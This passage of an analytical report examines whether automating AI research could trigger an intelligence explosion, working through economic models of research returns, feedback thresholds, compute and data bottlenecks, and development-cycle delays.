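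In this case a system did rewrite itself, but the gains did not accumulate because every session started from the original weights. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves, and no independent group appears to have repeated the result. An intelligence explosion would depend more on whether an edited model became better at making the next edit.

### Why automation alone does not bring acceleration

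Suppose a company replaces 1,000 human researchers with 1,000 AI researchers of equal ability, at equal cost. Research is fully automated, but it goes no faster. Progress speeds up if the company can afford more AI researchers than human ones, or if the AI researchers work faster. But that alone gives a single jump in speed. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI must also speed up research by more than diminishing returns slow it down.

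Even the jump from automating research may be small. Hyperdimensional starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that laboratories use computing power about four times as efficiently each year, so efficiency doubles every six months. If ten times as many researchers found ten times as much, the yearly gain would be 40-fold and efficiency would double about every ten weeks. But if people were already finding most of the practical improvements, automation might raise the yearly gain only to 4.8-fold. Efficiency would then double every 5.3 months, and few people outside the laboratory would notice the change.

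A large jump could transform AI even if progress then slowed. Suppose a human staff would need a year for the next doubling, and AI researchers, working ten times as fast, would need 1.2 months. Suppose also that each later doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the one before, even with help from better AI. The first ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, would take about three years and four months. The twelfth would take 14 months, which is longer than the human staff would have needed for the first.

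## How strong must the feedback be?

In 1995, Charles Jones published a standard economic equation for weighing research effort against rising difficulty. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady in the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially.

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *R* the research effort. In Jones's equation,

improvement in *A* per year = constant × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

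The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the yearly improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the yearly improvement by only about 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0, a fixed staff can keep doubling efficiency at a steady rate. If β is 1, a fixed staff adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

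### The threshold

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips might run twice as many AI researchers, so we assume that *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* makes the yearly gain proportional to *A*^(1+λ−β). This exponent is the elasticity of the yearly gain to the level already reached. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and doublings speed up. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

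| λ | β | λ/β | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.84 times as long | 5.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the same time | 10 years |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 25 years |

The ratio λ/β is the *return to research*, and under these assumptions an explosion requires it to be above 1. The return determines whether doublings speed up but not by how much. With a return of 2, for example, doublings speed up more slowly when λ is 0.5 than when it is 1.

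We can estimate the return before AI does any research. If efficiency is growing at a steady rate, the growth in effort must exactly offset the growth in difficulty. In Jones's equation, this happens when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort, and λ/β is the return. So if efficiency doubles three times while effort doubles twice, the return is 1.5.

### What the return to research has been

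Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results in various industries, products and firms. In each case, effort was rising while research productivity (the growth rate divided by the number of researchers) was falling sharply. For computer chips, they found the eighteenfold rise in effort that Thorstad cites.

This is good evidence that β is above 0, but it doesn't show that the return is below 1. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort doubled just over four times, so the return was about 5. Eth and Davidson give similar figures from Davidson's earlier work, about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for GPUs from 2006 to 2022. They think these figures may be somewhat too high, because chip makers also improved through practice and larger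 factories. But for the economy as a whole, the return is below 1, because research effort has grown faster than income per person.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied Jones's equation to software. The simplest method is to divide the growth in results by the growth in effort, but this gives only a rough answer when progress is uneven. The chess program Stockfish, for example, improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. Erdil and his co-authors therefore developed statistical methods that allow for random fluctuations and jumps. Eth and Davidson list the central estimates from their work:

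| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Image recognition (computation needed for training) | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Finding the best plan under linear constraints (linear programming) | 1.1 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these, because it uses the same kind of neural networks as language models and the estimate is about computation. The estimate's 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the return is probably above 1 but could be below it. Eth and Davidson also mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil and his co-authors worked. It suggests that the return for language models is at least as high.

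Their own rough estimate for algorithms in general is about 4, because the typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. They advise treating this estimate with great caution, since few of those programmers were trying to improve algorithms.

Effort is hard to measure in all of these fields. For image recognition, the analysts counted everyone who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. For chess, Erdil and colleagues point out that we could count either the people working on the leading programs or everyone who researches game-playing software. In a young field the narrower group often grows much faster, so counting only that group makes the return look lower. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but gave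 up because they couldn't tell which research on generators, bulbs and LEDs to count.

The statistical evidence that research effort matters at all is also weak. Erdil and colleagues report that they often could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that effort made no difference to progress. Few people believe this, but the estimates of λ are too imprecise to rule it out.

Counting only people also ignores computing power, which researchers need for experiments. Epoch estimates that training efficiency for image recognition doubled every nine months. At that rate, a return of 1.4 would mean that the number of researchers doubled about every 12.6 months. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power made up half of research effort and doubled every six months. Total effort would then have doubled about every eight months, and the return would be about 0.9. Counting computing power could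 therefore move the best estimate from above the threshold to below it.

Eth and Davidson discuss this problem, but they also argue for raising the estimates, because the figures leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after training, such as better tools around a model. Correcting each omission might double the return, so they put it at about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. The direction of these corrections seems right, but their size is a guess. If we count gains from better tools, we also have to count the people who build them, and their number may have grown faster than the number of other researchers.

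Even an accurate estimate of the historical return to research might not hold after automation. Jones's equation assumes that doubling the effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however many researchers there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. He argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Similarly, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work and combine the results.

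Better technology can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If that number grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual threshold still holds. If it grows more slowly, an explosion may take longer or not happen. In Trammell's model, a historical return below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a return above 1 no longer guarantees one. This weakens the case for an explosion, though Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce one.

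### From better algorithms to more research

The threshold so far assumes that research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two quantities that can in principle be measured. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises AI capability by *q*%, and 1% more capability raises research effort by *p*%. The core loop then has a strength of λ × *p* × *q*, and the direct effect of past discoveries has a strength of 1 − β. Since the two must add up to more than 1, subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives their condition:

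(λ/β) × *p* × *q* > 1

We multiply the return to research by the response of research effort to capability and by the response of capability to efficiency. The product has to be above 1.

This condition avoids some of the trouble with measuring intelligence. If we stretched the capability scale so that every gain looked twice as large in percentage terms, *q* would double and *p* would halve, so their product would stay the same. But we still need a measure of capability that tracks how useful a model is for research.

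Cunningham and colleagues estimate the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks.

1. Algorithmic efficiency and the stock of chips have both roughly tripled each year, and the staff of leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold, so they assume that research effort has tripled too. This gives a return to research of 1.
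2. Across many models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when training computation rises by a factor of 2.72 (the mathematical constant *e*), or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in computation would, so *q* is 6.5.
3. The condition then requires *p* to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

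Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. Equivalently, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by 4.5 points, and that increase has to double research effort to meet the condition.

To estimate how large the response has been, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or 0.087 in the units of the condition.

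The product is therefore 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Better AI has offset about 56% of the rise in difficulty, and growth in staff and chips has offset the rest. If λ and β are both 1 and staff and chips stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but they describe their calculation as very rough.

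### How far can we trust the 0.56?

The result depends heavily on the return to research and on the true size of the uplift (the factor by which AI raises people's output). The table shows the product for other values, still over 16 ECI points. It includes uplifts of 1.4- to 2-fold because technical workers reported gains of that size in a METR survey.

| Return to research | 1.4-fold uplift | 2-fold uplift | 4-fold uplift |
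|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (chess) | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1.4 (image recognition) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 2.4 (upper end for image recognition) | 0.33 | 0.68 | 1.35 |
| 4 (upper end for Eth and Davidson) | 0.55 | 1.13 | 2.25 |

With a fourfold uplift, the product passes 1 once the return is above about 1.8, well inside Eth and Davidson's range. With a return of 1, the uplift would have had to be nearly twelvefold for the product to reach 1. We should be careful with the lower rows, because most of the high returns come from counting only researchers as effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power.

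The growth of algorithmic efficiency is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all the steps of making a model. If effort triples each year, the products are 0.21 and 1.18. But effort may now be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. If total effort were growing fivefold a year, even the tenfold estimate would give a product of 0.81.

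There are stronger reasons to think the fourfold uplift is too high. Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate, and it comes from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one whose ECI score they use. It also concerns only the output of staff, who are one part of research effort. If staff account for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, making staff four times as productive would raise total effort only about 1.6-fold, and the product would fall to 0.19.

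Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the response, based on what companies spend. One extra ECI point seems to be worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of a model. If companies spend their money sensibly, the response of research effort to capability is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. With a return of 1, reaching the threshold would require companies to spend between about half and all of their research budget on running AI. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. With a share of 10%, the product would be between about 0.1 and 0.2.

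This second estimate relies on a 2023 study of older models, so it may be badly out of date. But like the correction for staff costs, it suggests that the product has been well below 0.56. Current feedback is probably below the threshold, unless the return to research is much higher than 1.

### Why the response could rise

The figure of 9% per point is an average over about a year and a half of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to increase. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-1 and GPT-2 were too weak to do much research. Cunningham and colleagues also expect companies to keep handing more work to AI. The rapid growth in OpenAI's spending on coding models suggests that the company finds AI's work much more valuable than it used to.

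An average can hide such a change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first 10 of the 16 points raised productivity to 1.5 times its starting level, and the last 6 raised it to 4 times that level. The average is the same, but the response over the last 6 points is about 0.16 per point, and the product is 1.06. Feedback could therefore have crossed the threshold recently even though the average stayed well below it. It could also fall back if some other input to research became scarce.

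So we need to know how much one more ECI point adds to research today. Most surveys cover the total benefit of using AI, and it is hard to work out the gain from a single point from that. A better test would be to give two successive models to similar teams and compare how much research they complete.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by a different route. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the number of people whom each infected person infects. An epidemic grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below. In his model, a small gain in AI's research ability leads to later gains, and its effects grow from one development cycle to the next if

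realised feedback / rate at which research gets harder > 1

Realised feedback is the benefit that better AI could bring to later research, multiplied by the fraction that survives testing, training and deployment. For example, suppose AI's potential feedback is twice as large as the rise in difficulty, but a company's staff have time to check and use only 40% of its good ideas. The reproduction number is then 0.8. If the company manages to use 60% of the ideas, the number rises to 1.2, even though the model is no more capable. This is why Burtsev argues that the change need not happen at any particular level of intelligence.

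If we measure ability by algorithmic efficiency, his reproduction number is the same as the product that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. The feedback is λ × *p* × *q*, and research gets harder at rate β. The calibration above would therefore put the reproduction number at 0.56.

Burtsev's most useful result is that fast progress isn't necessarily self-amplifying. In his basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up research but doesn't change the reproduction number, because gains and difficulties both arrive sooner.

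Feedback below the threshold can still make progress much faster. Suppose the return to research is 1 and a company triples its people and chips for research every year. Without AI's help, efficiency would triple every year. With a reproduction number of 0.56, Jones's equation implies that efficiency would eventually grow about twelvefold a year. That would look like an explosion from outside, but growth would slow down if the company stopped adding people and chips. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet AI's help cuts the time to reach the higher of two capability levels from 96 years to 74.

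Self-amplifying progress can also look ordinary. If the reproduction number is 1.05 and β is 1, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, which would be very hard to notice in benchmark scores. The delay in turning an improvement into a new model can hide the acceleration for longer. So neither a steep rise nor a steady trend in benchmark scores is enough to establish whether an explosion has begun.

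Burtsev chose the numbers in his simulations to show different kinds of behaviour, and he says nobody has directly measured how strong the feedback is or how quickly research gets harder. His dates are therefore not forecasts. The distinction between speed and self-amplification does not depend on those dates.

### When several weak loops are enough

A laboratory that can't sustain acceleration alone might do so with help from others. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three research groups each have a reproduction number below 1, but they learn enough from one another that their combined number is above 1. An estimate for one company, such as the 0.56 for Anthropic, could therefore miss part of the feedback.

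The same can happen between fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in each area of research can help the others, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

Suppose 1% better software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.6% and in chips by 0.5%, while 1% better chips raise the yearly improvement in chips by 0.6% and in software by 0.5%. Neither field would accelerate alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both are 1% better, the yearly improvement in each rises by 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1%, so together they accelerate. If better chips improved software research but better software did nothing for chip research, progress in both would slow down. With more fields,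 we would put all these elasticities in a table and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops and has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. It reached a singularity within six years when software research was fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors was automated. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The result suggests that a little automation in other sectors could matter a great deal, but the six years start only once software research is fully automated.

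World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains the economic part of the condition in terms of money, saying that growth is explosive when every dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration, mainly for simplicity and because these loops are slower. If the core loop contributes 0.56, revenue that pays for more chips and data would have to contribute the other 0.44. Checking this would require estimates of five more elasticities, including how much AI capability raises economic output, for which they found little direct evidence.

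## Could computing power, data or human work hold the feedback back?

The threshold for an explosion is based on the assumption that research effort grows in step with the supply of AI researchers. But those researchers also need chips to test ideas, data to train models and, for now, people to choose the questions. Any of these can become a *bottleneck*, a scarce input that limits progress however plentiful the others become. The more easily the plentiful inputs can replace the scarce one, the less it limits progress.

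### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as with gas and electric heating. They are complements if each is little use without the other, like buses and drivers. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. Inputs count as substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

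Suppose a laboratory's research labour becomes 100 times more plentiful, while its *experimental compute* (the computing power it uses to try out ideas) stays fixed. Labour starts with one third of the research budget and compute with two thirds. This is roughly the split that Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate for OpenAI. The standard formula is then

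research effort = [2/3 + 1/3 × 100^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 2, the inner exponent is one half, and effort rises to (2/3 + 10/3)² = 16 times its old level. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to 100^(1/3), so effort rises to about 4.6 times its old level.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16-fold | No limit |
| 1 | 4.6-fold | No limit |
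| 0.83 | 3.1-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the threshold. If σ is above 1, an explosion on fixed chips still requires a return to research above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labour's share must be above 1, so with a share of one third the return must be above 3. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth could keep accelerating only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed staff of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

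Even the middle case counts against an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the return are above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models when they measure effort by published papers. Their figures for OpenAI's staff and computing power imply a return of about 0.96. Dividing by three puts all of these estimates below 1.

### Evidence from the laboratories' spending

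To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected a total of 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so the two researchers could see how far the companies shifted from labour to compute.

When they measured compute by the number of calculations, σ came out at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Because larger models may need larger tests, they then measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the company's own training runs. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

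The same purchases can support both answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. Measured in compute, the company has moved strongly towards the cheaper input, and σ is 2. But suppose its training runs have also grown 100-fold. One full-size experiment then costs ten times as much as before relative to wages, and the company still runs the same number per researcher. Measured in full-size experiments, σ is 0, because the company has not replaced any of them with labour even though they have become more expensive.

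The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of possible full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate based on such experiments badly wrong. Their other estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices differently.

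The assumed ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Heavy spending on experiments also doesn't show that computing power is irreplaceable, since a company might buy a lot of it because it is cheap.

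Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments in which a laboratory gives researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compares how much each group discovers. The laboratory could also test how often improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the amount of labour as well, using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for people. Their cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

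Doubling the staff would probably reveal little about σ, though. In the worked case above, it raises effort 1.3-fold if σ is 2 and 1.2-fold if σ is 0.5, and ordinary luck in research could easily hide the difference. Ten times the labour would raise effort 3-fold if σ is 2 and 1.4-fold if σ is 0.5. A company could use AI agents to supply that much labour, but only a few companies have enough chips to run the test at the scale of the largest models.

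### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Growth in *training* compute may matter as well. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, undid improvements from that period, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, all the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. When they added published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

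Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, on which current language models are based. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the computing budgets of 2023 and got a 352-fold saving. The other change was a better way of dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text, which gave a 3.7-fold saving at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the researchers could reconstruct.

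Their largest models had only about 29 million adjustable numbers, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the trend would greatly change the figure of 352. But the pattern matters for an explosion on a fixed supply of chips. As companies trained larger models, the transformer, invented in 2017, saved more computation every year, and the usual statistics counted these growing savings as new algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of increasingly large transformers can appear to gain 63% in efficiency per year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with a simpler transformer.

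If training compute stopped growing, companies would keep the savings they already have but would get no further gains from this source. Progress on fixed chips might then be closer to the 1.5-fold a year estimated for small models, which would put the strength of the feedback at about 0.21 instead of 0.56.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If algorithm quality and training compute both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Making the algorithm ten times better leaves capability at 10,000 until training compute also increases.

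One reply is that companies found algorithms suited to large scale because they were expanding. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that use those chips better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible but untested. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* notes that the data we can gather are only indirectly relevant to the future we care about, in which total compute stays constant. Past data also don't show how many good small-scale algorithms remain to be found.

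The need for large-scale experiments could also slow the discovery of algorithms. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that remains true, laboratories can't find the best ideas with small-scale tests. Yet Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing only small models of several sizes. They already knew which design to test, so their success is weaker evidence that researchers could identify the next transformer this way.

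Not all of these findings count against an explosion. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some earlier analyses made an explosion look too likely by ignoring scale-dependent changes, but their overly conservative estimates of software progress had the opposite effect.

### Is better data the real source of progress?

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience in the field that a large fraction of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He grants exceptions, mainly the move to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but says this too depends on good datasets.

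Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), tried to separate the effects of model design and training data by experiment. They updated the design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, and the training text from a 2019 collection of web pages popular on Reddit to a far larger, more carefully filtered 2025 collection. Data accounted for most of the gain, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

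Gundlach and colleagues estimate that data contributed far less, no more than about threefold. They did no experiments on data, and they point out that prediction error is a poor way to compare datasets because it depends on which text the model has to predict. Better data may improve useful skills more than it improves prediction error, so both results could be roughly right.

Whether data holds back the feedback loop depends more on whether AI can produce the next improvement in data than on how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of web text gives a one-time boost. They expect the supply of reinforcement learning tasks to be easier to expand, because AI systems could help build them. If so, better data is another product of AI research, and Millidge could be right even if data is not a bottleneck. If the most valuable data have to come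 from human experts or slow events in the real world, collecting them will slow the loop.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a demanding version of the objection, that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. An explosion in AI research alone would need much less data, since laboratories already have records of their own code and experiments. Whether AI-made tasks can keep improving models over many generations remains untested. R-Zero's answers to its own problems became less reliable, which suggests that such tasks may not.

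### Human judgement and half-automated research

People still choose most of the research questions, and the evidence on whether AI could take over this task is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas got high ratings compared with human ones, and another in which AI did poorly at both choosing ideas and carrying them out. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. So AI's judgement seems to be improving. But such a comparison requires scoring the decisions, and nobody can score the hardest research choices for months.

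If AI automates every step of AI development except one, the remaining step limits the feedback. For example, if training a model has two necessary parts that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them, training will still cost at least $50 million.

| Efficiency of the part AI improves | Total cost | Overall efficiency | That part's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $100 million | 1 | 50% |
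| 2 times | $75 million | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 times | $55 million | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 times | $50.5 million | 1.98 | 1% |
| Infinite (the part is free) | $50 million | 2 | 0% |

Even if AI removes one part entirely, overall efficiency only doubles. The last column is also the elasticity of overall efficiency to the efficiency of the improving part. As this elasticity falls towards zero, the feedback loop weakens, and the acceleration is only temporary unless AI also learns to improve the other part.

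Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a similar limit on finding improvements. They compare an AI agent to a cheap robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. Suppose people pick half of the remaining apples for every $1 million spent, while robots work five times as fast but can reach only 60% of the apples. After $1 million, robots working alone leave 42% of the apples and people working alone leave 50%. After $2 million, the robots leave 40% and the people 25%, and spending more on the same robots achieves almost nothing because they have already picked nearly every apple they can reach.

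On this model, each new generation of AI brings a jump in progress, and then research returns to its old human pace. Cunningham and Shetty's evidence includes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two contributions from AI systems used standard programming tricks and saved about 1% each. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to his training code over two days. It found about 20 that helped, which together gave a gain of about 11%, but these were mostly adjustments to settings.

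This fits METR's finding, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, that agents working on the same kind of problem stop making much progress once a run has cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that the agents of March 2026 could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before their progress stalls. Newer agents can presumably do more, so this estimate will soon be out of date.

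The apple-picking model doesn't rule out an explosion. If there are plenty of apples just out of reach, each generation of agents could find enough improvements to make the next one reach higher. According to Cunningham and Shetty, an explosion requires that doubling the agents' reach, measured by the length of the tasks they can do, leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. The model is too pessimistic about AI's contribution because it leaves out the help AI gives human researchers and the new, easy improvements that become available when people make a deep discovery.

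### Ways round costly experiments

The fullest reply to the compute objection is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It starts from economists' estimates of σ in other industries, such as 0.7 for American manufacturing. If σ were the same for AI research, and labour and compute were equally important at the start, even unlimited AI labour could make progress only about six times faster. Forethought thinks that any ceiling below tenfold is implausible, and that σ for AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at about 30-fold or higher. But that result depends heavily on labour and compute starting out equally important. If compute starts with two thirds of the budget, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of 7.6-fold, which is in the range Forethought considers implausible.

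The figures from other industries are open to doubt because they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varied about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of having better ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its average one. Their median answer was six times. These are guesses about human researchers, and nobody has tested whether better automated researchers would save compute on the same scale.

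A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour had grown only about 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, most of that compute should have been wasted for lack of researchers. In the worked case with a σ of 0.5, no amount of extra compute could more than triple the effort of a fixed staff. This is a good argument against low values of σ for raw compute, but a weaker one against the view that full-size experiments are what matter, because those experiments grew with the models and used up much of the extra compute.

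Eth and Davidson respond to this problem by noting that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The number of experiments then grows along with AI labour, even though the number of chips doesn't, and the original threshold applies again. The efficiency gains are well documented, but it is unclear whether experiments on models of fixed capability remain useful as the best models improve. If each new idea needs a test that takes, say, 1% of the laboratory's chips, better algorithms do not raise the number of tests.

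Forethought answers that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the number of such near-frontier experiments kept falling because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. If the progress came from new discoveries, this would be strong evidence that a shortage of experiments doesn't hold research back. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress came from using older discoveries at larger scale, and would have continued even if the shortage had been slowing research.

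AI researchers might also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and learn more from small ones. They might also improve AI in ways that need few large experiments, such as building better tools around existing models. Forethought argues that only one of these routes has to work, since researchers would choose whichever made the best use of abundant labour. The argument is reasonable, but each route could run out, as the easy ones would under the apple-picking model. No published experiment has yet measured how long the gains last when a laboratory gets far more AI labour but no more chips. Forethought itself gives only a 10–40% chance that software could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year without new hardware.

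## How fast and how far could an explosion go, and how soon would the economy feel it?

Feedback above the threshold could make AI far more capable than humans within months, or produce a mild acceleration that fades after a few years. The speed depends largely on how long each improvement takes to produce a better AI researcher, and the extent depends on how much improvement is possible. The economy may take much longer to change than the laboratories do.

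### The delay in the loop

A better algorithm helps AI researchers find the next one only after someone has built it into a new model, tested the model and put it to work. Burtsev includes this delay in his equations. If the delay is six months and the reproduction number is 1.2, a small extra gain today leads to one at most 1.2 times as large after six months, 1.44 times after a year and 2.07 times after two years. If the reproduction number is 2, the effects can double every six months.

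In Burtsev's model, the feedback cannot grow faster than the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay. For a half-year delay, the limit is about 1.4 per year (0.69/0.5) if the reproduction number is 2, and about 0.36 per year (0.18/0.5) if it is 1.2. The corresponding doubling times are half a year and 1.9 years.

More people and chips bring a laboratory closer to this limit, but only a shorter development cycle can take it past the limit. Suppose the reproduction number is 2 and the laboratory works at a pace that makes the remaining problems 2.7 times harder each year. The effects of a gain then double about every 16 months. At ten times that pace they double every seven months, and at a hundred times that pace they still take just over six months to double.

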